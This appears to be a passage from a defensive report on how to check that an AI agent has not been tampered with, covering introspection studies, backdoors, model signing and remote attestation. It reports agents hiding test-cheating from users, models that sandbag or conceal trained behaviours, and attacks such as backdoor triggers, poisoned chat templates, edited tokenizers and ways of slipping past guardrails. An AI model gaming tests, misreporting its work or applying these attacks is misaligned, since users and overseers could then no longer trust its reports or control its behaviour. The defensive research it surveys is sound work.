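The 45% in the table comes from *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which examined 467 episodes in which five models cheated on programming tasks. In 97% of them, the agent recognized in its reasoning that the tests conflicted with the specification. In 55%, the agent at least partly disclosed the cheating in its report to the user. In 34%, the agent recognized the conflict in its reasoning but either left it out of the report or implied that the code followed the specification. Nobody had questioned these agents, so a direct question might have led to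 more admissions.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four kinds of lie detector on language models and concluded that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. On models instructed to lie, all four worked better as the models became more capable, but three did much worse on models trained to hold a hidden belief that contradicts what they say. The fourth, which reads the model's written reasoning, kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs showed up in that reasoning. Even a perfect lie detector would miss tampering that the agent had no information about, because the agent's denial would be false without being a lie.

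### What an agent can find out about itself

That situation is probably the normal one. A model works from its context, which doesn't include its weights or the harness's code unless someone puts them there. The library agent can read its system prompt and notes, but it has no approved copies to compare them with. Its only record of earlier sessions is those notes, which someone may have edited. The hosting company could give it a tool that hashes the weights file, but the agent would only be repeating the tool's output, and an intruder who controls the harness can make the tool return anything.

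Dai and Fan (2026), in *Do You Feel Dizzy?*, studied a simple case, whether a model can tell how coarsely the computer running it rounds numbers, which matters for cases like the quietly compressed model. They ran the small model Qwen3-1.7B in nine number formats and asked it to pick the one in use. It was correct 11.5% of the time, about what guessing would give.

The researchers then gave the model a way to detect its own format. They took an unused entry in its vocabulary and set the entry's numbers so that each format rounds them into a different pattern. Added components carry the pattern forward and turn it into words. With these in place, the model correctly named its format in 99.9% of trials. It could also distinguish three formats in which the original weights are identical and only the arithmetic differs. But when the researchers overwrote the internal pattern with another format's,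 the model reported the false format in 86–87% of trials, excluding the coarsest format. The method could help an operator find an accidental misconfiguration, but an attacker who can edit the model can forge the pattern.

### Whether models notice a planted change

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models noticed changes to their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt about a word such as "dust", subtracted the average for other words, and added the resulting pattern to the model's activations during a different conversation. In that conversation, the prompt explained that someone might be injecting thoughts and asked whether the model detected one. The model succeeded only if it named the concept and had reported the injection before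 mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have worked out the answer from its own output.

The ability is real but unreliable. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best settings, and the production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

But the library's visitor hasn't explained any experiment to the agent. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, and just 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept. At those rates, a "yes" would raise the visitor's estimate only from 10% to about 19%.

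Follow-up work suggests that models can detect injections better than they usually do. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections with no false alarms. When the researchers suppressed the internal pattern behind its refusals, detection rose to 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% by showing it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, and false alarms rose by only 0.6%. That's encouraging for research, but it also means that an agent's answer depends heavily on the rest of its context, which an attacker may be able to write to.

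The best detection rates come from training. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report injections. The best model detected 95.5% of injected concepts it hadn't seen in training, again with no false alarms, while the untrained models detected 0–8%. But in tests on one of the models, detection fell to nearly zero for patterns that pointed in directions unlike those used in training, and an attacker might choose such a direction. The trained models were also easier to push into wrong answers than the originals, so noticing an intervention didn't help them resist it.

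It is unclear how much self-inspection any of this involves. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) warns that in small models an injection can tilt every answer towards "yes", even when the question is whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) avoided yes-or-no questions by altering a model's processing of one of nine sentences and asking it which one. OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but only 37.7% when they made it six layers later. A simple classifier reading the model's activations scored 99.1% on the first-layer change. The classifier even beat chance on an untrained network, so the change must leave a trace that is easy to find.

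*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) found a wider gap between models' internal states and what they report. Ferrara injected a pattern associated with pain into three open models. The models almost never reported it, although a classifier could tell it from sadness with 98–100% accuracy. Someone with access to a model's activations would probably do better to read them directly than to ask the model.

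### Whether models can describe what training put into them

An intruder at the hosting company is more likely to swap the weights file than to edit activations during a conversation. So it matters whether a model can describe behaviour that someone has trained into it.

Early evidence suggested that a model might be able to report accurately on itself. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. Models without such training do much worse. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure, then compared the predictions with measured behaviour on nine evaluations. The average correlation was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24,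 but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead gave 0.28. The models seemed to be describing a typical AI assistant. They also understated harmful behaviour more when asked about themselves.

If an altered agent answers questions about itself from a general picture of AI assistants, it will describe the assistant it was supposed to be, so a visiting agent's description of itself can't show that it is uncompromised.

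Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, had more success with a small add-on to the weights. They trained hundreds of copies of a model to have known quirks, then trained a single add-on that makes any copy describe its own quirk. They tested it on 56 models that had concerning hidden behaviours, including covert geopolitical loyalties, and that earlier researchers had trained not to confess when questioned. With the add-on, 50 of the 56 correctly described their hidden behaviour at least some of the time. An automated investigator succeeded 59% of the time using the add-on, against 53% using the next-best tool.

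The add-on also produces many false alarms. When attached to a model without a planted behaviour, it tends to make the model describe one from the training set. In one test, two models that secretly underperformed described behaviour of that kind in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for models that had other problems. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2, which is useful evidence but far from proof. The add-on also requires access to the weights, so it can help an auditor but not someone who can only chat with the model.

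Backdoors are even harder for a model to report. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to misbehave when they saw a trigger, then asked each to name it. Both scored zero, even though the researchers had explained what a backdoor is. This is probably because the models had learned that the trigger leads to the behaviour, and language models are often poor at working back from the behaviour to the trigger.

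### Why a challenge doesn't help

Computers usually prove their identity by answering a challenge. The checker sends a fresh random number, and the other side signs it with a private key. An old reply can't be reused because the number is different each time. This works only because nobody but the key's owner can produce the signature.

The library agent has no such advantage. The visitor could set it a riddle or ask it to continue an odd sentence, but any copy of the same weights given the same context can produce the same range of replies, so a copy running in a thief's harness would pass the test. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone who holds a model file can copy it indefinitely, with no cryptographic difference between the copies.

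An impostor can pass for the agent without having a copy of it. A fake help desk page, for example, can forward a visitor's test questions to the real agent and send back its replies, changing only the answer about where to re-enter her card number. Someone who has never learned chess can hold his own against a grandmaster by post in the same way, by secretly playing a second grandmaster and passing the moves between them.

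A key can prevent this if the signature covers the details of the request. Otsuka and colleagues describe a draft internet standard in which the agent signs the address it is contacting, the time and a one-off number with every request, so a stolen message can't be used elsewhere. But the agent has to keep the key somewhere. If the key is in the context, the model can repeat it, and a visitor or a malicious catalogue record may get it to do so. An instruction never to reveal the key may help, but it is only more text in the context, and the model may not follow it.

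The harness could keep the key where the model can't see it and do the signing itself. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which a separate vault holds the credentials and gives the agent only references to them. This protects the key well, but the signature then shows only that the vault or the harness took part. It would look the same whatever model weights were running.

### A secret phrase is a password

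Perhaps the developer could put the secret in the weights. It might train the model to answer "heron" whenever someone types a particular nonsense phrase. Let $c$ be an ordinary message and $c \oplus s$ the same message with the secret phrase $s$ added. The developer wants

$$P(\text{heron} \mid c \oplus s) \ge \alpha, \qquad P(\text{heron} \mid c) \le \lambda,$$

with $\alpha$ close to 1 and $\lambda$ close to 0. Apart from the harmless reply, this is essentially the definition of a backdoor that Shen and colleagues use, and the developer would build it in the same way, by mixing examples of the phrase and its reply into the training data. One of their backdoors used the word "SUDO" as the trigger, which made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

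The agent would then have a password, but a rather weak one, because every copy of the weights would contain it. The first person to use it reveals the phrase and the reply to the hosting company, which can record them and program any other model to respond the same way. Someone who has the weights may also be able to recover the phrase. Shen and colleagues had their poisoned models propose triggers, tested whether each one worked, and rewarded the better guesses. After brief training, the models abruptly began producing the right trigger. The method assumes that the searcher knows what the trigger does, an assumption that is easily met if the library has announced that it uses a countersign.

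Even a correct reply would be weak evidence that nobody has changed the model. A trained-in behaviour can survive further training, so an intruder could retrain the model to give false advice about fines and it might still answer "heron". The phrase is better suited to tracing where a copied model came from.

### A valid login can belong to an altered agent

Many agents have credentials, and the industry is working on better ones. Otsuka and colleagues describe SPIRE, a program that issues short-lived certificates to software. Before issuing a certificate, SPIRE checks properties of the program requesting it, such as the account it runs under, the cloud machine it runs on and the hash of its container image (the package that holds the software). Another program on the same machine therefore can't get the agent's certificate just by requesting it.

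This does defend against impostors, but Otsuka and colleagues argue that every current mechanism authenticates the "container" of identity and not its "content", meaning the weights, the system prompt and the intent behind the next action. Suppose the library's host packages the harness in a software container that loads the weights from a separate disk. If someone replaces the weights file, the container's hash stays the same. The agent restarts, passes the same checks and receives a valid certificate, even though its model has been altered.

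Some identity documents offer even less assurance. Agents that use Google's A2A protocol publish an "Agent Card" listing their skills and how to contact them. The publisher can sign the card, but the publisher also wrote it, and no third party vouches for where the model came from or how it behaves.

A hijacked agent also keeps its login, as in Li's example of the doctored log. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* that fixed access rules can't detect instructions injected through documents, web pages or stored memory.

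The likelihood ratio also applies to a valid login. An outsider's fake agent will usually fail a certificate check, so a pass is strong evidence against that kind of impostor. But if an insider has changed the real agent's weights, or a document has hijacked it, the check passes just as it would for an intact agent, and the ratio is 1. A valid login is therefore evidence of the agent's identity but doesn't show whether the agent is intact, which is what the visitor had asked.

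One proposal that Otsuka and colleagues describe puts a hash of the model's parameters into the identity document, so that changing the model invalidates its identity. This is closer to what the visitor needs, but it works only if the hash of the model actually running is computed by someone trustworthy, which rules out the agent and a dishonest host.

The evidence therefore has to come from outside the agent, from something with a signing key that whoever tampered with the agent can't use. The model's publisher can sign the weights file before anyone installs it, and a chip in the host's machine can sign a record of the software the machine loaded. The visitor would also need a way to tie a signed statement to the machine answering her, since an impostor could relay a genuine one.

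## Hashes, signatures and records of where a model came from

The company that hosts the library's agent probably downloaded the model from a public hub such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, where people can upload an altered copy of someone else's model under a familiar name. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), says in OpenSSF's interview *Signing the Future* (2026) that several Hugging Face accounts offer Llama models. One belongs to Meta, which makes Llama, and the others to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions to show that a model's name doesn't prove where it came from. A signature would let the host distinguish Meta's models from the malicious versions.

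### Signing a model, step by step

A model usually arrives as a folder of files, so the publisher signs a list of them. The main standard for this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. With the details that CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) adds (CoSAI is an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI), the process goes like this:

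1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the folder. It can hash very large files in pieces.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so no model format has to change.
4. If the publisher uses the signing service Sigstore, a public log records the signature.
5. Before loading the model, the user's program checks the signature and the signer's identity, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

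If $M$ is the manifest, $\sigma$ the signature, $f_i$ a file on the user's disk and $h_i$ the hash that the manifest gives for it, the model passes when

$$\text{Verify}(M, \sigma, \text{expected signer}) = \text{true} \quad \text{and} \quad H(f_i) = h_i \text{ for every } i.$$

The user has to specify the "expected signer". Someone who uploads a doctored copy of Llama can sign it under their own name, and a program that checked only whether the signature was valid would accept it. The program should also reject any file that the manifest doesn't list, because otherwise an intruder could add a new file without changing the signed ones. CoSAI recommends checking right after the download and again just before loading, since someone could change the files in between.

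OMS works with ordinary long-lived keys, but OpenSSF recommends Sigstore because publishers then have no permanent key to protect. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that Sigstore uses temporary keys tied to a login and records signatures in a public log called Rekor. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Kaggle prototype that did all of this when a user uploaded a model, with no extra work for the user. A publisher who watches the log can notice fraudulent signatures in its name, although the log can't prevent them.

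Some companies have adopted model signing, but adoption is uneven. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) also lists IBM and Cohere as adopters. The October 2025 release of the signing tool, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labelled "Alpha".

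Signature checking lags behind signing, so a host can easily download a signed model and never check the signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcement on the downloading side "remains manual", although an add-on for one common server system can run the check automatically. In July 2026, Maruseac still described automatic checks by PyTorch and similar model-loading frameworks as something for the future.

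### What the signature has to cover

If the hosting company checks only the weights, it will miss an edited tokenizer, because the weights will still match their hash. A language model outputs numbers, and the tokenizer is the file that lists the piece of text each number stands for. NVIDIA gives an example in which the model correctly outputs the number for "deny" but an edited tokenizer turns it into "allow". If someone did this to the library agent, a visitor might ask whether she owes a fine and read "yes" when the model had output the number for "no".

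The template that arranges a conversation for the model is at least as sensitive. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added hidden instructions to the templates of eighteen models, meant to take effect only when a user's message contained a trigger phrase. Average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present, and they measured no loss when it was absent. Hugging Face's automated security scans didn't flag the altered files. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, altered the text that users saw from fifteen models by changing only the surrounding code and a settings file.

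OMS can cover all these files in one manifest, but a model's developer can't sign parts that other people write. For the library agent, the work might divide like this:

| Part | Who could sign it | What could get through if nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer and template | The model's developer | A "no" that reads as "yes", or a hidden instruction |
| Adapter (a small file that modifies the weights) | Whoever trained it | New behaviour on top of untouched weights |
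| Compressed copy of the weights | Whoever compressed it | A different model under the original's name |
| Loading code and harness | The hosting company | Code that checks one model and loads another |
| System prompt | The library | An instruction to send visitors to a fake renewal page |
| Tool descriptions | The hosting company | A search tool that passes visitors' questions to an outsider |

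OpenSSF plans to extend signing to datasets and to the instruction files that agents read. This should require little new code, because the existing tool treats a model as just a folder of files. The main burden is upkeep. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every round of retraining or compression requires new hashes and a new signature.

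If the library signed a prompt last year and has since corrected it, an intruder can put the old prompt back and its signature will still be valid. The checker therefore needs to know which version is current as well as who signed it.

### Models that the customer never downloads

Many operators don't download a model. They send text to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic and name the model they want. Some names refer to a dated snapshot, which the provider promises not to change, while others silently point to whichever version the provider currently recommends. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's customers could ask for `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` or for `gpt-4o`, which the company moved from one snapshot to the next.

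A customer who wants to know whether the model has changed should request it by its snapshot name, because under the general name a sudden change in the answers could come from either an upgrade or an attack. But the snapshot name is only the provider's statement about what it is running. It also may not cover the software around the model, where the faults that degraded Claude's answers in August 2025 occurred.

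The customer can't check the model by hashing it, because computing a hash requires the whole file and the provider keeps the file secret. The customer also can't identify the model from its answers, since two different sets of weights can give the same answers to any questions the customer asks. The provider could publish the hash without revealing the weights. An auditor with access to the provider's machines could then compare the file with the published hash, and the provider couldn't later claim it had promised a different model. But the hash wouldn't show that the customer's answers came from that model.

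On a public hub, by contrast, anyone who pins a particular revision of a model can download it and hash the files.

### Records of training, and swapped weights

A signature made at publication does not show what happened to the model before then. CoSAI therefore distinguishes an integrity claim, that a model has a particular hash, from a provenance claim, that a particular process produced the model from particular inputs. Someone has to sign either kind of claim, and the user has to decide whether to believe the signer. For ordinary software, SLSA is a framework for recording who built a program, the instructions and settings they used, and the hashes of the components that went into it. The equivalent for a model would list its datasets, training code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save during training.

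Banerjee and Aarne's report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argues for keeping such records on security grounds. Their main worry about the weights is that an attacker could train a poisoned model elsewhere and replace the real one with it. Banerjee, writing separately, notes that such a swap "sidesteps every data-level defense entirely", so a developer could protect its training data perfectly and still serve the attacker's model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints, having several people approve a model before it goes into service, and regularly checking the deployed weights against a reference hash.

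Comparing a model file's hash with the recorded one takes little compute and works well against a crude swap, because any other model will have a different hash. How often to check depends on how long the host can tolerate serving the wrong model. A host that checks every night may serve the wrong model for most of a day, and an intruder who restores the original file before each check may never be caught. Showing that the hashed file is the one in use requires separate evidence from the machine itself.

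Signing only the finished model also leaves it unprotected during training. Maruseac mentions interns sabotaging other interns' training runs by corrupting checkpoints, so that the runs restarted from damaged weights and produced worse models. A signature on each checkpoint would expose a change made after signing. CoSAI adds that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release, and recommends signing at both points.

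A complete record of training would be enormous. Banerjee and Aarne list what it might hold for every step, including the weights before and after, the batch of data and the random seeds, and they expect storage to become a bottleneck. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take 14 petabytes for the weights alone. Hashes of those saved copies would take about 3 megabytes. But a hash is useful only to someone who has the matching file or can recreate it, so a developer that kept only the hashes couldn't do much with them.

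Good records of the training data would also let a developer run the entire set back through the finished model and watch for bad behaviour, as Banerjee suggests. This could reveal a backdoor along with its trigger. It would be expensive, and the developer might need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. It would also probably miss backdoors whose trigger never appears in the training data, and researchers have already created such backdoors.

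### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature doesn't make a model safe, since someone may have planted a backdoor before the publisher signed it. CoSAI says signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Maruseac argues for signing on the grounds that nobody can tell whether a model is malicious by looking at its weights.

An attacker who steals a signing key can also sign anything with it. Sigstore's temporary keys reduce this risk, but they depend on the publisher's login, so an attacker who takes over that account can sign in the publisher's name.

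If a model's developer signs its files, a host can check the signature instead of trusting whoever stores them. Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, reported that the July 2026 intrusion reached the hub's production infrastructure. A "verified" badge on the hub's own page is much weaker evidence than the developer's signature, because an intruder who controls the hub might be able to forge the badge.

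### Thompson's argument and the replies to it

The program that checks signatures was itself built with other software, which could also be compromised. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, using the example of a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into a program a computer can run. He described altering a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice that change, so he added a second one that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. He could then delete them from the source code. Every later compiler would still carry the attack, and nobody could find it by reading the source.

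A compiler like that could also produce a signature checker that approves one particular doctored model. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you didn't entirely create yourself, which would rule out nearly all the code anyone uses.

One response is to have many people build the same program and compare the results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) recounts how volunteers and engineers spent a decade making this possible for Debian, a widely used version of Linux. In continuous tests, over 96% of packages in one release are now bit-for-bit identical when built twice under deliberately varied conditions. An intruder who corrupts one build machine will produce a file that doesn't match everyone else's. But if all the builders use Thompson's compiler, they will all get the same corrupted file, and the comparison won't reveal the problem.

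David A. Wheeler answered that case in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). Take the suspect compiler $A$, its source code $s$, and an unrelated compiler $T$. Write $T(s)$ for the program that $T$ produces from $s$, which is itself a compiler. Use it to compile $s$ again, and compare the result with $A$:

$$\big(T(s)\big)(s) \overset{?}{=} A$$

The first-stage compiler $T(s)$ will usually differ from $A$ in its bytes, because different compilers translate the same code differently. But if neither has been tampered with, they behave the same way, so they should produce identical output when compiling $s$, provided that $A$ was built from $s$ using itself and the process has no randomness. If the outputs match, $A$ corresponds to its source unless $T$ carries the same hidden attack. $T$ doesn't have to be trustworthy in general, so an attacker would have to corrupt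 two unrelated compilers in compatible ways. Thompson's attack is still possible, but much harder to hide.

### From rebuilding programs to rebuilding models

The model file that people run on their own computers is often a compressed copy made by a third party, so the developer's signature on the original can't match it. The third party can sign the copy, but as Liu and Tsai point out, so can someone who added a backdoor while compressing it. To tie the copy to the original, a checker has to repeat the compression and get the same file.

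Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded repositories of one popular format in August 2026. Of the 198 that contained a suitable file, none recorded everything needed to repeat the compression exactly, because the format has no field for the missing information, such as the compiler and its settings. They then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories, and succeeded with one using only what the publisher's notes disclosed. When they added two details the notes omitted, the compiler's rounding behaviour and the precision of each part of the model, they reproduced seven on one common type of processor. Fixing the rounding behaviour with a single compiler setting had no detectable effect on quality in the one model they measured, so publishers could solve much of this problem fairly easily.

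Training is much harder to reproduce exactly. Small numerical differences can matter even in compression, because some compressed models depend on statistics that the publisher gets by running the original model over sample text. When Liu and Tsai recomputed these statistics for one model from the same text, none of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. The typical difference was about 5 parts in 100,000, yet the differences changed 141 of the 335 blocks of numbers in the compressed file. A training run does far more arithmetic, often across thousands of chips, and each step starts from the result of the last, so tiny differences can grow. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play, and they call for research on training that gives the same result every time.

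Few organizations could afford to repeat the training of a leading model, and its developer is unlikely to hand over the data. An auditor with access could repeat a few stretches between saved checkpoints, but if a run has 1,000 stretches and someone tampered with one, repeating 50 at random gives only a 5% chance of finding it. Wheeler's method, which relies on two honest compilers leading to the same final program, has no obvious counterpart for models, because two different training programs given the same data will almost certainly produce different weights. Repeating the training exactly also wouldn't reveal data that was poisoned from the start, because it would produce the same poisoned model.

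## Remote attestation: proving what a distant machine is running

The library's host could download properly signed weights, check the signature, and then answer visitors with a different model. Remote attestation is meant to rule that out by having the machine's processor sign a record of the software it has loaded.

### The roles and the protocol

The IETF's architecture divides the work into roles. The attester is the machine being checked, the verifier evaluates the evidence from it, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the hardware, and a reference value provider supplies the approved hashes. For the library agent, the host's machine is the attester. The library can act as the verifier or hire someone to do it, and both the library and its visitors are relying parties.

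The evidence has to come from a part of the machine that the host can't rewrite. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can attest to what it runs. On servers, it is now usually a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the whole virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) explains that each device has a unique built-in key pair, for which the vendor issues a certificate, so a stranger can tell a real chip from a program imitating one.

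For the library agent, the exchange could go like this:

1. The library's verifier sends the machine a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The processor already holds a measurement, which is the hash it computed of the virtual machine's software as that software loaded.
3. The software inside the virtual machine creates a key pair for the coming connection. It passes the nonce and a hash of the public key to the processor.
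4. The processor combines the measurement, the nonce and the key hash into a report and signs it with a key whose certificate leads back to the chip maker.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the firmware version, and compares the measurement with the reference values.
6. If everything matches, the two sides agree on a session key, and visitors' questions can start to flow.

If $m$ is the measurement, $n$ the nonce, $pk$ the public key and $R$ the set of approved measurements, the report is

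$$\rho = \text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(m,\; n,\; H(pk)\big)$$

and the verifier accepts it only if the signature is genuine, $n$ is the number it just sent, $pk$ is the key at the other end of the connection, and $m \in R$.

The nonce stops the host from replaying an old report, and the signature stops it from making up a report that contains the approved hash. A challenge works here, unlike with the agent itself, because only one chip is supposed to hold the key.

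The report includes the connection's public key to prevent relaying, in which a dishonest host could use one unmodified machine to produce reports and answer visitors from another. Only a machine that holds the matching private key can complete the connection, so the host can't use the first machine's report for the second. The same check would expose a fake help desk page that forwards questions to the real agent.

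Ordinary web infrastructure often breaks this link. Many load balancers and content delivery networks decrypt traffic and encrypt it again on the way through, as Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a draft led by the US nonprofit MITRE. The visitor's connection therefore ends at the intermediary, whose key isn't the one in the report. Spina and colleagues think this affects most real deployments. One remedy is to run a second encrypted channel inside the first. Some companies already do this, but nobody has standardized it.

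The visitor also has to decide whose checking to trust. Some cloud companies verify the chip's report themselves and give the customer a signed summary, so a visitor who relies on that summary has to trust the cloud company too. Spina and colleagues suggest that end users, who usually haven't chosen the cloud company, should by default accept only evidence that traces directly to the chip maker. In practice, her browser or an app would have to make this check for her.

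### What goes into the measurement

The host can include the harness, the tool descriptions, the tokenizer and the system prompt in the measured software, but the weights need different treatment because of their size. Spina and colleagues note that the files can exceed 100 gigabytes and that hashing them at start-up would cause an unacceptable delay. They recommend encrypting the weights with a method that detects any alteration when the machine decrypts the file. A separate key server releases the decryption key only after the machine passes attestation, so a machine that fails can't load the model. Failure must have a consequence like this because, as the Trusted Computing Group observes, a verifier that only logs its results where nobody looks does nothing for security.

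The agent's notes and search results have no reference value to match. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that a trusted computer can ensure that a program fetched its data from a particular website, but not that the data is correct. The library agent could prove that a record came from the real catalogue, but the record could still contain a malicious sentence.

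If the host writes the software and also supplies the approved hash, a successful check shows only that the host is running what it said it would run. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash becomes meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit or a public copy of the program. It suggests that vendors publish the programs they deploy, with a public log to prevent later tampering. The log doesn't ensure that anyone reads the code, but it stops an operator from deploying a malicious build and hiding it afterwards.

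### Graphics processors

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary confidential virtual machine protects only the main processor's memory, so the host's software can still access the weights once they reach the GPU. An attacker could pass attestation on the main processor and still tamper with the model on the GPU.

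Recent NVIDIA GPUs such as the H100 have a confidential mode that closes this gap. The GPU uses its own key to sign a report on its firmware and whether confidential mode is on. The software in the virtual machine checks this report before using the GPU. The two then authenticate each other, agree on keys and encrypt everything that passes between them.

The library now has two reports, from chips made by two companies, and needs to know that they describe the same machine. In Bodea and colleagues' system, the processor's signed report includes a hash of the GPU's report. Spina and colleagues instead require the machine to derive the GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the processor's, so that the verifier can recompute it. A server with eight GPUs must produce eight GPU reports, and Spina and colleagues would fail the whole machine if any one report is bad.

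### Proof-of-Guardrail

An agent's developer may want to prove one fact about the agent while keeping the rest secret. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system for this, described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's inputs, answers or tool calls. Users normally have to trust the developer's claim that it is running.

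The developer wraps an open-source guardrail in a small program and loads it into a TEE, which measures it. Only then does the wrapper load the developer's private agent, whose messages and tool calls all have to pass through the wrapper. For each answer $r$ to a user's message $x$, the TEE signs a report that contains the wrapper's measurement $m$ and a commitment

$$d = H(x, r).$$

Without seeing the agent's system prompt, the user can compute the expected $m$ from the public source code and $d$ from the conversation, then check the signature against the platform's published key. If both values match and the signature is valid, this guardrail ran when the agent produced this answer.

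Jin and colleagues tried it with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with GPT-5.1 as the model. They simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed report in 100, and the answer shown to the user in another 100. Verification detected all 210 changes. This was expected, since each change alters a hash or breaks the signature, so the result mainly shows that they implemented the design correctly.

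Inside the TEE, the guardrails and the agent's answers took 25% to 38% longer. In one test, the average answer time rose from about 2.1 seconds to 2.8. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking it about 5. The hourly cost rose 18.5-fold, from $0.0104 to $0.192, because the whole guardrail runtime has to fit in the enclave's memory, which requires a bigger machine. This adds roughly $130 a month, which a business would hardly notice but which might matter to someone running a free chatbot.

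However, the proof has a large gap because it doesn't cover the models. The wrapper called GPT-5.1 through an outside interface, so the model was not measured, and neither was Llama Guard 3, which judged whether content was safe. The wrapper can prove that it contacted the genuine service, but users have to decide for themselves whether to trust what that service was running. The proof therefore leaves out the weights, one of the five quantities in Matsuoka's expression for an agent's behaviour.

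The private agent isn't measured either, because it loads after the measurement. A flaw in the wrapper might let the agent run commands inside the enclave and get around the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting what the developer supplies to prompts and other material that can't execute.

The paper also warns against treating proof that a guardrail is running as proof of safety. In its test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail to find wording that gets past it, and then truthfully advertise that the guardrail is running.

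### Reports that cover more of the agent

Bodea and colleagues' system, Omega, brings the model inside the protected boundary. The processor measures a small monitor program, which then starts the rest of the platform. Omega measures each further layer as it loads and continues only if the layer matches its reference value. It runs the exchange of nonce, reports and keys only when a user first connects. After that, it produces a short report for each task, which combines stored hashes of the model, any adapters and the agent's policy with new hashes of the user's input and the result.

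Reusing the stored hashes saves a good deal of time, since measuring the entire stack again for every action would be slow. Running each agent in a separate confidential virtual machine is also slow. Bodea and colleagues found that each one takes about 18 seconds to start. With Omega, a visitor could get something like a receipt, showing her question and which model and adapter produced the answer.

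Omega also encrypts the agent's persistent memory and numbers each entry with a trusted counter, so the host can't edit a note or restore an old version without detection. But if a visitor persuades the agent to write a false note about fines, Omega protects that note in the same way. Bodea and colleagues also assume that a component keeps behaving according to its measurement once Omega has validated it, and they don't try to defend against a later compromise.

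Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, attest to how a model came about or what it did, as well as which file it is. Their system runs an operation in a TEE and signs hashes of the inputs and outputs. For one answer $r$ to a question $q$, from a model $M$ with a tokenizer $M_{tok}$, the evidence consists of

$$h(q),\quad h(M),\quad h(M_{tok}),\quad h(r)$$

and the GPU's own report. For a longer chat it also includes a hash of the conversation so far. For a benchmark test it includes hashes of the test data and the score, and for fine-tuning, the original model, the data, the settings and the resulting model.

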